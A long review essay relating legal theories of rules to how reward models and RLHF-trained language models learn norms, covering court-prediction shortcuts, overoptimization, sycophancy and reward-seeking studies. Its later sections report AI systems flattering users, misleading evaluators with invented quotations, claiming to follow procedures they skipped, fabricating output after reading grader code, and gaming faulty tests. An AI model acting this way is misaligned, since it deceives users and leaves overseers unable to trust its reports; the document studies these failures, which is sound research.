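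A court writes its account of the facts after it has heard the evidence and decided whom to believe, so the account may reflect the verdict. In an experiment that Medvedeva and McBride describe, Medvedeva, Ustun and colleagues trained models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints by individuals against states. Their best model had an F1 score of 92 with facts taken from final judgments, but 64 with facts the court had published soon after receiving each complaint. F1 scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of a category's cases that a model finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are right. Some of the drop may have another cause, since early documents also leave out relevant facts that emerge later.

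*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) identifies some of the superficial cues a model relied on when predicting whether the court had found any violation of the human rights convention. More than a third of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected the complaint on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without considering its merits. The dataset labeled all of these "no violation". The published facts in such cases nearly always open with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, and their paragraph numbers are lower. The model learned to use both cues. Adding the word "represented" to a case in which the court had found a violation could reverse the prediction, and deleting the paragraph numbers from the test cases lowered the average F1 score from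 81 to 51. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) reports that the way researchers construct labels for this court's cases changes how a trained model behaves.

Under Holmes's test, a fact matters if it changes the prediction. Paragraph numbers and the identity of the accused state would therefore both matter in human rights law, because both predicted the outcome, though neither was a legal reason for it. Holmes could exclude paragraph numbers by limiting the test to predictions made before the decision, when the numbers don't exist yet, but that wouldn't exclude the state's identity, which is known from the start.

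Retraining the model without paragraph numbers brought the score back to 83. Santosh and colleagues then asked an expert on the court to pick out words that were predictive but legally irrelevant. They adjusted the training so that the model's internal representation of a case would carry less information about those words, the length of the text and the accused state. The model still scored about 82.

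They also estimated which paragraphs each prediction depended on most and compared these with the paragraphs the expert had marked as relevant. Randomly chosen paragraphs matched the expert's 28% of the time, compared with 30% for the original model's paragraphs and 34% for those of the most thoroughly corrected model. These figures come from a small set of cases and a single expert, and methods for locating what a prediction depends on are imprecise. Still, the original model had an F1 score above 80 while relying on paragraphs hardly more relevant than a random selection.

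Phrases can reveal an outcome too. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) collected 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes such as unfair dismissal. Their models used a description of each claim and a summary of the facts to predict whether the claimant had won, lost or received some other outcome. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments and had been told to leave out the result. Watson and colleagues then had a language model flag phrases that might reveal the result anyway, such as "claimant failed to". It flagged 200 of the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best simple model used.

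| What the model could use | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| All phrases in training, flagged phrases removed for the test | 60.9 |
| Flagged phrases removed before training | 61.6 |

Law PhD students specializing in employment law scored about 51 on the same material. The model outscored them when given only the flagged phrases, but it did almost as well without ever being given those phrases.

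However, the list of phrases is rough. On a sample of 30, the language model agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time about which ones gave the result away. One phrase that weighed heavily toward a win was "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of "unauthorised deduction from wages", a type of claim that a lawyer would want to know about. So the list probably includes some legitimate information, and some real giveaways probably weren't removed.

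### Predicting decisions before courts make them

For the US Supreme Court term that began in October 2002, a group of scholars tried to predict every case before the court decided it, once with a statistical model and once with a panel of legal experts. Eliot (2020) recounts in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* that the model used a few crude features that anyone could observe without legal training. The experts could draw on the details of the case and on individual justices' past statements. The model correctly predicted about 75% of the outcomes and the experts about 59%. The person who runs FantasySCOTUS, a league for predicting the court's decisions, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that AI agents are now far more accurate than the league's old algorithm, though the post offers no figures.

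*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) forecasts whether ordinary lawsuits will end in a win, a loss or a settlement, using only filings made before the outcome. About 60% of the forecasts were correct, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common outcome. The most confident forecasts of a win or a loss, available for about 5% of documents, were correct 95 to 97% of the time. The outcomes of comparable earlier cases were the strongest signal, followed by the area of law and the types of parties.

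Earlier cases are what a lawyer would cite in court, but the type of party is harder to interpret. If banks win most of their suits against individuals, the judges may favor banks, or banks may keep better records and sue only when they have a strong case. Either way, "bank" would be a useful predictor, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which explanation is true.

Predictors can also learn the habits of a particular judge. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists considerations for these decisions but gives no method for weighing them. Zambrano trained some models on the rulings of a single judge and another on the pooled rulings of many judges. The single-judge models were consistently better, with F1 scores of up to 92.9, compared with 82.6 for the general model,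 even though the general model had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The patterns learned from one judge did not carry over to others.

Zambrano takes this as support for legal realism. But Hart, who accepted judicial discretion, would have expected it too in child custody, which Zambrano chose because the rules leave so much open. The single-judge models may also have picked up local differences. Courts ruled for the mother in 59% of rulings from Bourges and 73% of those from Douai, and the families in the two places may have differed, not only the judges.

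Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 civil lawsuits in US federal trial courts and showed that cases there go to judges at random. Judges' biographies and early-career citation records still predicted their decisions. Because the cases were randomly assigned, differences in caseload can't explain this.

Most reward models resemble Zambrano's general model because they pool many raters' choices. Pooling averages out quirks unique to one rater but keeps those that most raters share, such as a liking for bullet points.

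### A language model as judge

The forecasting models learned from records of who won, whereas a general language model learns mainly from what people write, including judges' long explanations of their reasons. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested what OpenAI's GPT-4o had learned from this writing by repeating an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Versions of the case file differed in whether they made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

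Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy didn't. Law students who took part in the same experiment had responded similarly. But the defendant's character influenced the judges, and precedent had less effect on them.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another version, told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. So even when asked to predict a ruling, GPT-4o gave the answer that precedent supported, which was a poor prediction of how these judges ruled.

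The reward model in the medical example did the opposite, reproducing the raters' error and missing the standard. The difference in training material is a likely reason. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that AI learns the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and has no access to the motives behind the decisions. Judges describe their own work in much the same terms. In a 2025 conversation with Rapoport, Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, said that if the law compelled her to create a bad precedent she would "hold my nose and do it". That may accurately describe how she decides, but a model trained on many such statements would predict that other judges do the same.

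Whether the model or the judges did better depends on how judges should decide cases. Posner and Saran suspect that the judges did better, since experienced judges depart from rules that would lead to a bad result, and few people would want law students on the bench. A positivist could reply that sympathy for a war criminal is no reason to ignore precedent. There is less room for disagreement in a second experiment Posner described, about which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while AI models applied the rules without a mistake.

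GPT-4o is now an old model, and one war crimes case is a small test. No one had trained it on thousands of judges' votes, the way developers train reward models on raters' choices. With that training, it might well have learned to take sympathy into account.

### Right verdicts and wrong reasons

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing between them, so researchers can examine the reasons as well as the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares such critiques with human critiques of the same answers. In one example, the answers were two explanations of the French Revolution. The human critic preferred the first because the second contained historical errors. The reward model also chose the first, but its critique described both as factually correct and praised the first for its structure.

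Models often chose the right answer but gave a flawed critique. When the choice was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a small model trained specifically as a reward model. On mathematics problems, however, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

Arithmetic explains much of the contrast. Suppose a reward model spots the decisive flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses in the other 40%. Half the guesses succeed, so it chooses correctly in

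60% + 20% = 80%

of pairs, but a quarter of its correct choices are lucky guesses. A mathematics problem may have thousands of possible answers, and a bad method seldom hits on the right one.

A "flawed" critique here is one that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged unlike the human critique. Two careful readers can fault the same answer for different reasons, so some of these critiques may have been good. On 49 critiques that Wang and colleagues had checked by hand, versions of this comparison were right 80% to 94% of the time. A written critique may also differ from what actually led to the choice. Even so, people's written reasons seem to contain information that their choices leave out. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded two small models for writing critiques that matched the human ones, the models became better at predicting which answer people had preferred.

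*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, measured how far reward models respond to style, using pairs of answers in which one had more of a single feature, such as length, jargon, vagueness or flattery. The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs, and their choices differed from people's about 40% of the time. In human preference data, these features had a slight negative correlation with being chosen, averaging −0.12, while in a strong reward model's choices the correlation was +0.36. The raters didn't prefer these features on average, so they can't have passed on such a preference. The reward model had apparently learned to favor features found in some good answers as if those features made the answers good.

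Legal questions allow a closer comparison with a standard. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese, ranging from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each task. An automatic scorer applied it, and the researchers kept a pair only if a human checker agreed with the scorer about which answer was better. The labels therefore reflect a stated standard more than anyone's general impression.

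Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 chose the better answer 87% of the time, while the best models trained specifically as reward models did so about 78% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law. But much of the gap may be due to model size. Two of the reward models had about 8 billion parameters and scored 78%, while an untuned general model of the same size and family scored 76%. Since guessing would score only 50%, the reward models had learned something from verdicts on everyday requests that also applied to law, or at least their training had not erased it. Ability in law didn't guarantee good judgment of legal answers either, since an 8-billion-parameter model specialized in law scored 75%.

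When Claude Opus 4.7 was given a reference answer, the equivalent of the data tables in the medical example, its score rose to 92% and it made over a third fewer errors. Most of the other models tested this way improved by 5 to 8 percentage points.

The benchmark can't fully separate good legal judgment from a preference for long answers. The better answers averaged 643 units of text and the worse ones 482. In tasks that required a decision, the averages were 648 and 346. A reward model that favored only length would probably do better than chance.

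### Learning from a weaker judge

Optimists expect a capable model to see past its evaluators' mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

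(larger model's score − small model's score) / (score with correct labels − small model's score)

Suppose a small model is right 60% of the time, and a larger model would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the larger model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's flawed labels, it has recovered half the gap. If it copied the small model perfectly, including its mistakes, it would recover none of the gap.

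On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing to over 40%, depending on how far apart the two models were. Recovery was lowest in reward modeling, where the labels were predictions of which reply people would prefer. There, the larger model usually recovered about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%.

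Burns and colleagues suspected that this kind of training works best when the larger model already represents the task clearly and needs only a hint about what to do. Pretraining probably gives a model a clear representation of whether a film review is favorable, but it may not give an equally clear one of which of two helpful replies a group of raters would choose. They also warned that their experiment might make the method look better than it is. Little in a large model's training teaches it to predict a small model's mistakes, but it learns to predict people from an enormous amount of human writing, so human errors may be much easier for it to imitate, which is the worry behind Christiano's human simulator.

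A later study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, found that the gains depend heavily on the two models knowing different things. The stronger model can correct a mistake if it has information that its teacher lacked, but an error they share passes from the teacher to the stronger model. The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes it riskier to use one strong model to judge another. Even a model that knows the right answer may learn to give a different one if the labels predictably reward it, as the flawed rewards did in Harris and colleagues' experiment with one-digit sums.

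### The question put to the raters

In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (2023), Balagopalan and colleagues showed that labels depend on whether people know they are applying a rule. They wrote policies, such as a dress code and an apartment building's ban on aggressive dogs, and collected pictures that might show violations. One group answered factual questions, such as whether the dog looked aggressive, without being told about any policy. The researchers used these answers to work out whether each picture showed a violation. Another group read the policy and judged this directly.

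The factual answers implied more violations than people found when they applied the rule themselves. The difference ranged from about 8% for the clothing pictures to 20% for the dog pictures. Models trained on the factual labels predicted too many violations and did worst on pictures that people disagreed about.

This is unsurprising given Hart's account of rules. Someone who knows that a "yes" will count against a dog's owner may consider what the ban is for and let a growling terrier pass, while someone who is only describing the dog has no reason to think about that. The labels from people who know about the ban may be too lenient, and knowing a rule doesn't ensure that a judge applies it well. But a developer who wants a model to learn a rule can't assume that the model can learn it from labels for the features the rule mentions.

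Preference data raise a similar problem. A rater could honestly pick one summary when asked "Which summary do you prefer?" and another when asked "Which summary matches the report?", but the database records the click the same way in both cases.

### How the four positions fare

The realist's best evidence is the French custody study, where knowing the judge improved predictions more than having many times as many rulings. The human rights cases are harder for a realist, because paragraph numbers predicted the decisions without influencing any judge. If law is whatever forecasts the court, it includes those paragraph numbers. Limiting law to what influences judges would exclude them, but a model's accuracy can't show which features have that influence. The reward models that overvalued jargon and vagueness raise a more practical problem, since they departed from both the raters' pattern of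 judgments and any standard behind it.

Positivists can accommodate all these results because they never expected accurate prediction to require knowledge of the rule. But a theory that fits every outcome gets little support from any of them. Their distinction between predicting verdicts and knowing the rule is most useful where the standard can be stated separately from the verdicts, as in the legal rubrics and the dress code. It is much harder to apply in the war crimes experiment, where experienced judges depart from precedent and scholars disagree about whether they were wrong to do so.

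The record is mixed for optimists. Court models kept most of their accuracy when researchers removed obvious shortcuts, so useful information remained in the cases, and larger models corrected many of a weaker model's errors on language tasks. But the corrected human rights model still relied mostly on paragraphs that the expert considered irrelevant, and in the original experiments recovery was weakest for reward modeling, the task that matters most here. Optimists may find a better argument in GPT-4o, which had a firm grasp of precedent, probably from pretraining on legal writing in which judges give their reasons. If so, it learned the norm more from the reasons than from the verdicts, and a developer might do better to preserve what a model learned in pretraining than to rely on labels to teach it again.

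Sceptics are right that a good score doesn't show what a model has learned. Watson and colleagues got similar scores from models that used quite different evidence. They could tell the models apart by choosing what to remove, retraining, and testing again. The same method can be used to check a reward model for shortcuts, since the model can't behave differently while it is being checked. But the method takes a lot of work and depends on someone suspecting the right cue. A policy trained against a reward model may find cues that nobody suspected, because finding them earns it more reward.

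## What happens to correctness when a model is trained for approval

Raters in the medical example favor the wrong summary only slightly, and the reward model predicts that preference accurately. But a policy trained against this reward model can end up writing the wrong summary almost every time, because the last step of RLHF trains the policy to produce high-scoring outputs, not to estimate how many raters would choose each one.

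### From a 60% lean to a 98% habit

Developers usually train the policy to maximize its average reward minus β times its divergence from the starting model. Making an output more likely earns more of that output's reward, but the penalty grows with the logarithm of the increase. At the best balance, the reward minus β × ln(new probability / starting probability) is the same for every output, because otherwise the policy could gain by moving some probability from one output to another. Rearranging gives

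new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two outputs:

new odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the confident summary and the hedged one. With β = 1, the odds become 1.5 to 1, and the policy writes the wrong summary 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With the same raters but β = 0.1, the odds become exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, and the policy writes the wrong summary 98% of the time.

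Best-of-N sampling can produce much the same result without training the policy. The starting model writes several outputs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. With six outputs, the user sees a hedged summary only if all six are hedged, so the chance of a wrong summary is 1 − 0.5⁶, again about 98%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes when optimization increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Optimization multiplies tendencies the starting model already has, so a model that starts out assigning high probability to the correct answer is partly protected. With β = 0.1 and the same reward gap, a wrong summary that began as one output in a million would still be only about one in 17,000, while one that began as one in 1,000 would become about one in 18.

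They also show that average rewards can mislead a developer about what strong optimization will do. Suppose every answer that corrects the user gets a reward of 0.3. Of the answers that agree with him, nine in ten get 0 and one in ten is charming enough to get 1, so agreement averages only 0.1. If the model starts out equally likely to agree or correct, mild optimization (β = 2) reduces agreement slightly, to 48%. Strong optimization (β = 0.1) raises it to 99%, because the model then gives the charming answers almost every time.

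In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps were common and changed the policy's behavior in every configuration. However, the formula describes an ideal optimizer, which real training only approximates.

### Overoptimization

The 0.41 gap is an error the reward model learned from the raters. Reward models also make errors that the raters didn't, such as giving higher scores to jargon and vagueness, and a policy can exploit those too.

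Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimized against a model that predicts raters' judgments. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept climbing, but the large model's score for the same outputs rose and then fell, which they called overoptimization.

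If *d* is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, these formulas fit the large model's score:

best-of-N sampling: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The first formula peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the gain disappears at four times the divergence at the peak. Under the second formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

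Random error in the reward model doesn't easily explain the fall in the true score. If the smaller model's score were the true score plus normally distributed noise, optimization would select partly for lucky noise, so the true score would rise more slowly than the smaller model's score, but it would keep rising. The penalty on divergence didn't help much. It made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run would, without giving a better true score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

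Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but this doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much additional comparisons help. They proved that, in a simplified setting, the gain in true quality can't exceed

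σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is how widely answers vary in quality, K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence. In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain followed the square root of ln M, which grows by only 40% over that 500-fold range. The pattern held even when noise reversed a third of the labels.

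Gao et al. and Aouad et al. each used one model both to label the comparisons and to judge the results, so their experiments measure how far a policy drifts from the verdicts it was trained on. This drift should worry even a realist who thinks the raters' verdicts are the standard, because an overoptimized policy loses the approval it was trained to win. Collecting more comparisons delays this loss but doesn't correct mistakes that the raters share.

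### Raters who approve more wrong answers

An output that exploits a flaw in a reward model may look absurd to a person. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training also makes wrong outputs more convincing to people.

In one task, the model answered questions about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgments, which gave the evaluators a reason to look for mistakes.

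| Task and reward | Change in approval | Correctness | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | about 52% before, 50% after | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on this task | +6.0 points | little change | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | little change | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

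With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers after training. They would have done better by tossing a coin.

The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics that sounded more authoritative than the untrained model's, and it no longer switched from defending one option to defending the other. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

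Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the true answers. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the reward model never saw the passage, and the policy saw so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The policy mostly learned to always choose "A" or always choose "B". When the critics gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training against the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again, the newer model did barely better than guessing.

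The critics found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming models or repeat the human part of the study. They accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The original study's first author told them that the missing passage matched the conditions of earlier research, in which human judges hadn't seen the full text either.

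The original results therefore provide little evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. But together, the two sets of experiments suggest that it would do so when the evaluator lacks the evidence to check whether an answer is correct. Without access to the passage, the reward model could reward an argument only for sounding right, like medical raters who never open the tables. When the reward model could check the argument against the passage, the same kind of training made the policy much more accurate.

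### Flattering the user

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

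OpenAI's checks before the release failed. The company gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. User approval was therefore part of both the training reward and the test of whether training had worked, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on both. OpenAI already had a written specification that discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

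More recent tests also find sycophancy in current models, though they measure different behaviors. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the term "regressive sycophancy" for abandoning a correct answer under pressure from the user. It separately measures how often a model echoes the user's opinions and how often it avoids challenging the user's self-image. Only regressive sycophancy can always be checked against a right answer. If a model agrees with a user's taste in music, for example, the agreement may not be sycophantic.

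*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) controls for the possibility that a model changes its answer because it doesn't know the right one. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly, even when the options are swapped. A user's wrong opinion still changed the answer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 32.8% of these questions. Objections that offered no alternative answer changed 38.6%, which is harder to explain as the model treating the user's opinion as evidence. The same objections changed only 0.8% of the answers of Google's Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size.

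*FIGS* (2026) tests eight recent models in longer conversations. Their failure rates on its sycophancy test ranged from 26.2%, for xAI's Grok 4.6, to 64.4%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. When told to put accuracy first, all eight failed more often at what the benchmark calls calibrated validation, which is roughly giving people the support that their situation warrants. The failure rate on this measure rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The reply that wins approval can therefore also be the correct one, as when someone's situation warrants comfort and a blunt reply would be wrong.

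These tests show how finished models behave, but most of them can't show which stage of training caused that behavior. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which sycophancy increased after training on preferences, but they note that most of this evidence is observational.

### Evaluators who see only the report

Sometimes evaluators lack evidence of what the model did. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each of fifty files individually. The assistant agrees, then summarizes all fifty with one batch command. Its written report may look just like one from an assistant that opened each file individually.

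Shin ran this task on six models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Under the default wording, no model followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it.

Nine people then read the text from 29 pairs of sessions, without the logs of what the models had done. In 15 cases the model had followed its instructions, and the majority of readers recognized none of them. AI judges given the same text did better but were right at most 60% of the time. A simple program that checked the logs was right at least 95% of the time. If readers like these had supplied the training rewards, a model would have gained nothing by following its instructions.

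Shin's proof shows that when training rewards text without observing actions, some of the highest-reward policies serve the user better than others, and the reward doesn't distinguish them. This is weaker than Shin's claim that such a gap is inevitable. The reward doesn't favor the disobedient policy either, so something else must lead training to it. One plausible cause is that the model could use one batch command instead of fifty separate ones. When Shin removed the batch tool, compliance rose from 0% to 75%.

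The models also complied far more often in some other conditions. When asked to record a reason for each decision, they did so 97% of the time, which Shin suggests is because raters like detailed explanations. But they masked private data before analyzing it only 4% of the time, even with no batch tool available. Adding an explicit "do NOT batch read" to the file task raised compliance to 90% or more in four of the six models, while GPT-4o stayed at zero. So for most of the models, the default result may partly reflect how weakly the prompt stated the rule. All but one of the experiments tested models that other companies had already trained, and Shin couldn't inspect the rewards used, so the link to training remains a hypothesis.

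### A legal model that stopped answering

An automated grader can have an even narrower view. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that measured only how lawyerly an answer looked:

r = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

They measured each feature in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped it at 3 in either direction, so the highest possible reward was 6. The formula had no term for whether the response contained an answer or whether that answer was correct.

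During training, the reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, the same as guessing, to 7.2%. Almost all of the fall came from questions the model didn't answer. It had been told to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of outputs that did so dropped from 90% to 11%. Citations per output rose about tenfold, and average length rose from 107 to 193 words.

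The model could maximize this reward by writing long essays that never answered the question. Two equally long essays with the same citations and legal terms earn the same reward, even if only one of them ends with an answer. A bare "Answer: Yes" earns about −1.1, even if it is correct, while the model's outputs averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training.

That argument explains why answering earned no reward, but not why it would lower the reward. Answering probably lowered it because each output was limited to 256 tokens. The formula kept rewarding extra length up to about 308 words, more than would fit, and the instructions put the answer last. By the second half of training, outputs averaged 250 tokens. Many answers may have been cut off, and Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet distinguish this from a learned preference for not committing to an answer. When the trained model did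 answer, it was right 66% of the time, but on only about 35 questions, too few to show whether it had kept its legal ability.

The experiment is useful because its whole standard of approval fits on one line, so anyone can see what it leaves out. No lawyer approved these outputs, and no developer would knowingly use such a crude reward for a legal product. But the reward models developers do use may have similar omissions that are much harder to find.

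### When the test itself is wrong

Automatic tests of correctness can also contain errors and loopholes. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight situations that allowed specification gaming, which means scoring well by doing something a model's developers and users didn't want.

In the programming tasks, one test expected the wrong output, so only an incorrect program could pass every test. In an office task, the model had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing. The grader checked only that each summary existed and had the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grader's code and then made up a summary of the missing article. In a customer service task, a model could raise its average rating by offering the feedback link to friendly customers and withholding it from angry ones.

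Every model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the eight situations. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, did so least often. Their developers have since replaced all three.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in which the second model had received additional reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. This training increased gaming by between 32% and 170%, so a model that had gamed 20% of tasks would then game between 26% and 54%. The increase averaged 301% on programming tasks and 43% on the others.

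Part of this increase reflects ability, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to find the loophole. The researchers lacked the companies' training records, so they couldn't tell whether the models had earned rewards for similar tricks in training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

Gaming also fell when the prompt named the loophole and told the model not to use it, in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a low rate to begin with. It nearly disappeared in a task about sales quotas but fell much less in the programming tasks. A developer can only forbid loopholes that someone has noticed, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

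### Approved mistakes and the model's aim

A model that passes a faulty test may not have been trying to please the grader. Suppose it changes a correct program to match the test's incorrect expected output. It could have produced the same program in any of three ways. It may have taken the test as the best evidence of what the customer wanted, as a human programmer might. It may have learned in training to keep editing until every test passes, without representing anyone's wishes. Or it may have recognized that the test was wrong and gone along with it for the score.

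The other studies are open to similar doubts. The reading model that invented quotations rarely had enough of the passage to work out the right answer, and the legal model may have run out of space. Even a model that abandons an answer it can get right could be deferring to the user because it underrates its own reliability.

When the US standards agency NIST decides what counts as cheating on an evaluation, it doesn't consider what the model intended or understood, because a solution that violates the evaluator's intent makes the score invalid either way. That rule is sensible for scoring a test, but a developer deciding whether to trust the model with other work also needs to know why it violated that intent. A model that misread the test may behave well once someone corrects it, while one that was trying to satisfy the grader will look for another flaw in the grading. To tell them apart,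 researchers have to change what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same.

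## Whether trained models aim at the norm or at the grader

Researchers trained a game-playing agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. Running right and seeking the coin looked the same while the coin stayed there, so only moving the coin could show the difference.

A model that tries to write correct programs and one that tries to satisfy its grader also behave alike, as long as the grader passes correct programs and fails incorrect ones. To tell them apart, an experimenter can change what the model believes its grader rewards, which is the equivalent of moving the coin.

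Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, did this with several models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A "belief" is any information in the network that affects what the model does. A model that has only picked up a habit that happens to score well isn't reward-seeking in this sense, because new information about the grader wouldn't change the habit. The definition doesn't specify why a model would pursue its grader's approval. The model might do so for its own sake or to keep developers from modifying some other goal, and its behavior would look the same in either case while the grader is present.

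### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to change a model's belief about what a grader rewards would be to state the new belief in the prompt. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and stray data beside the request suggested that a grader would reward even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model worked out what the grader seemed to reward and answered 4. But models are often suspicious of such prompts. In another test, a model sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward that. Its answer alone would not have revealed this reason.

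Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated an invented fact as true. They then trained the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. The invented facts concerned questions of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to build a list in one compact line or in a longer loop. In one document, for example, OpenAI's graders took the compact form as a sign of expertise. The documents never described how AI models responded to these preferences, because the model under study might then simply have imitated that behavior.

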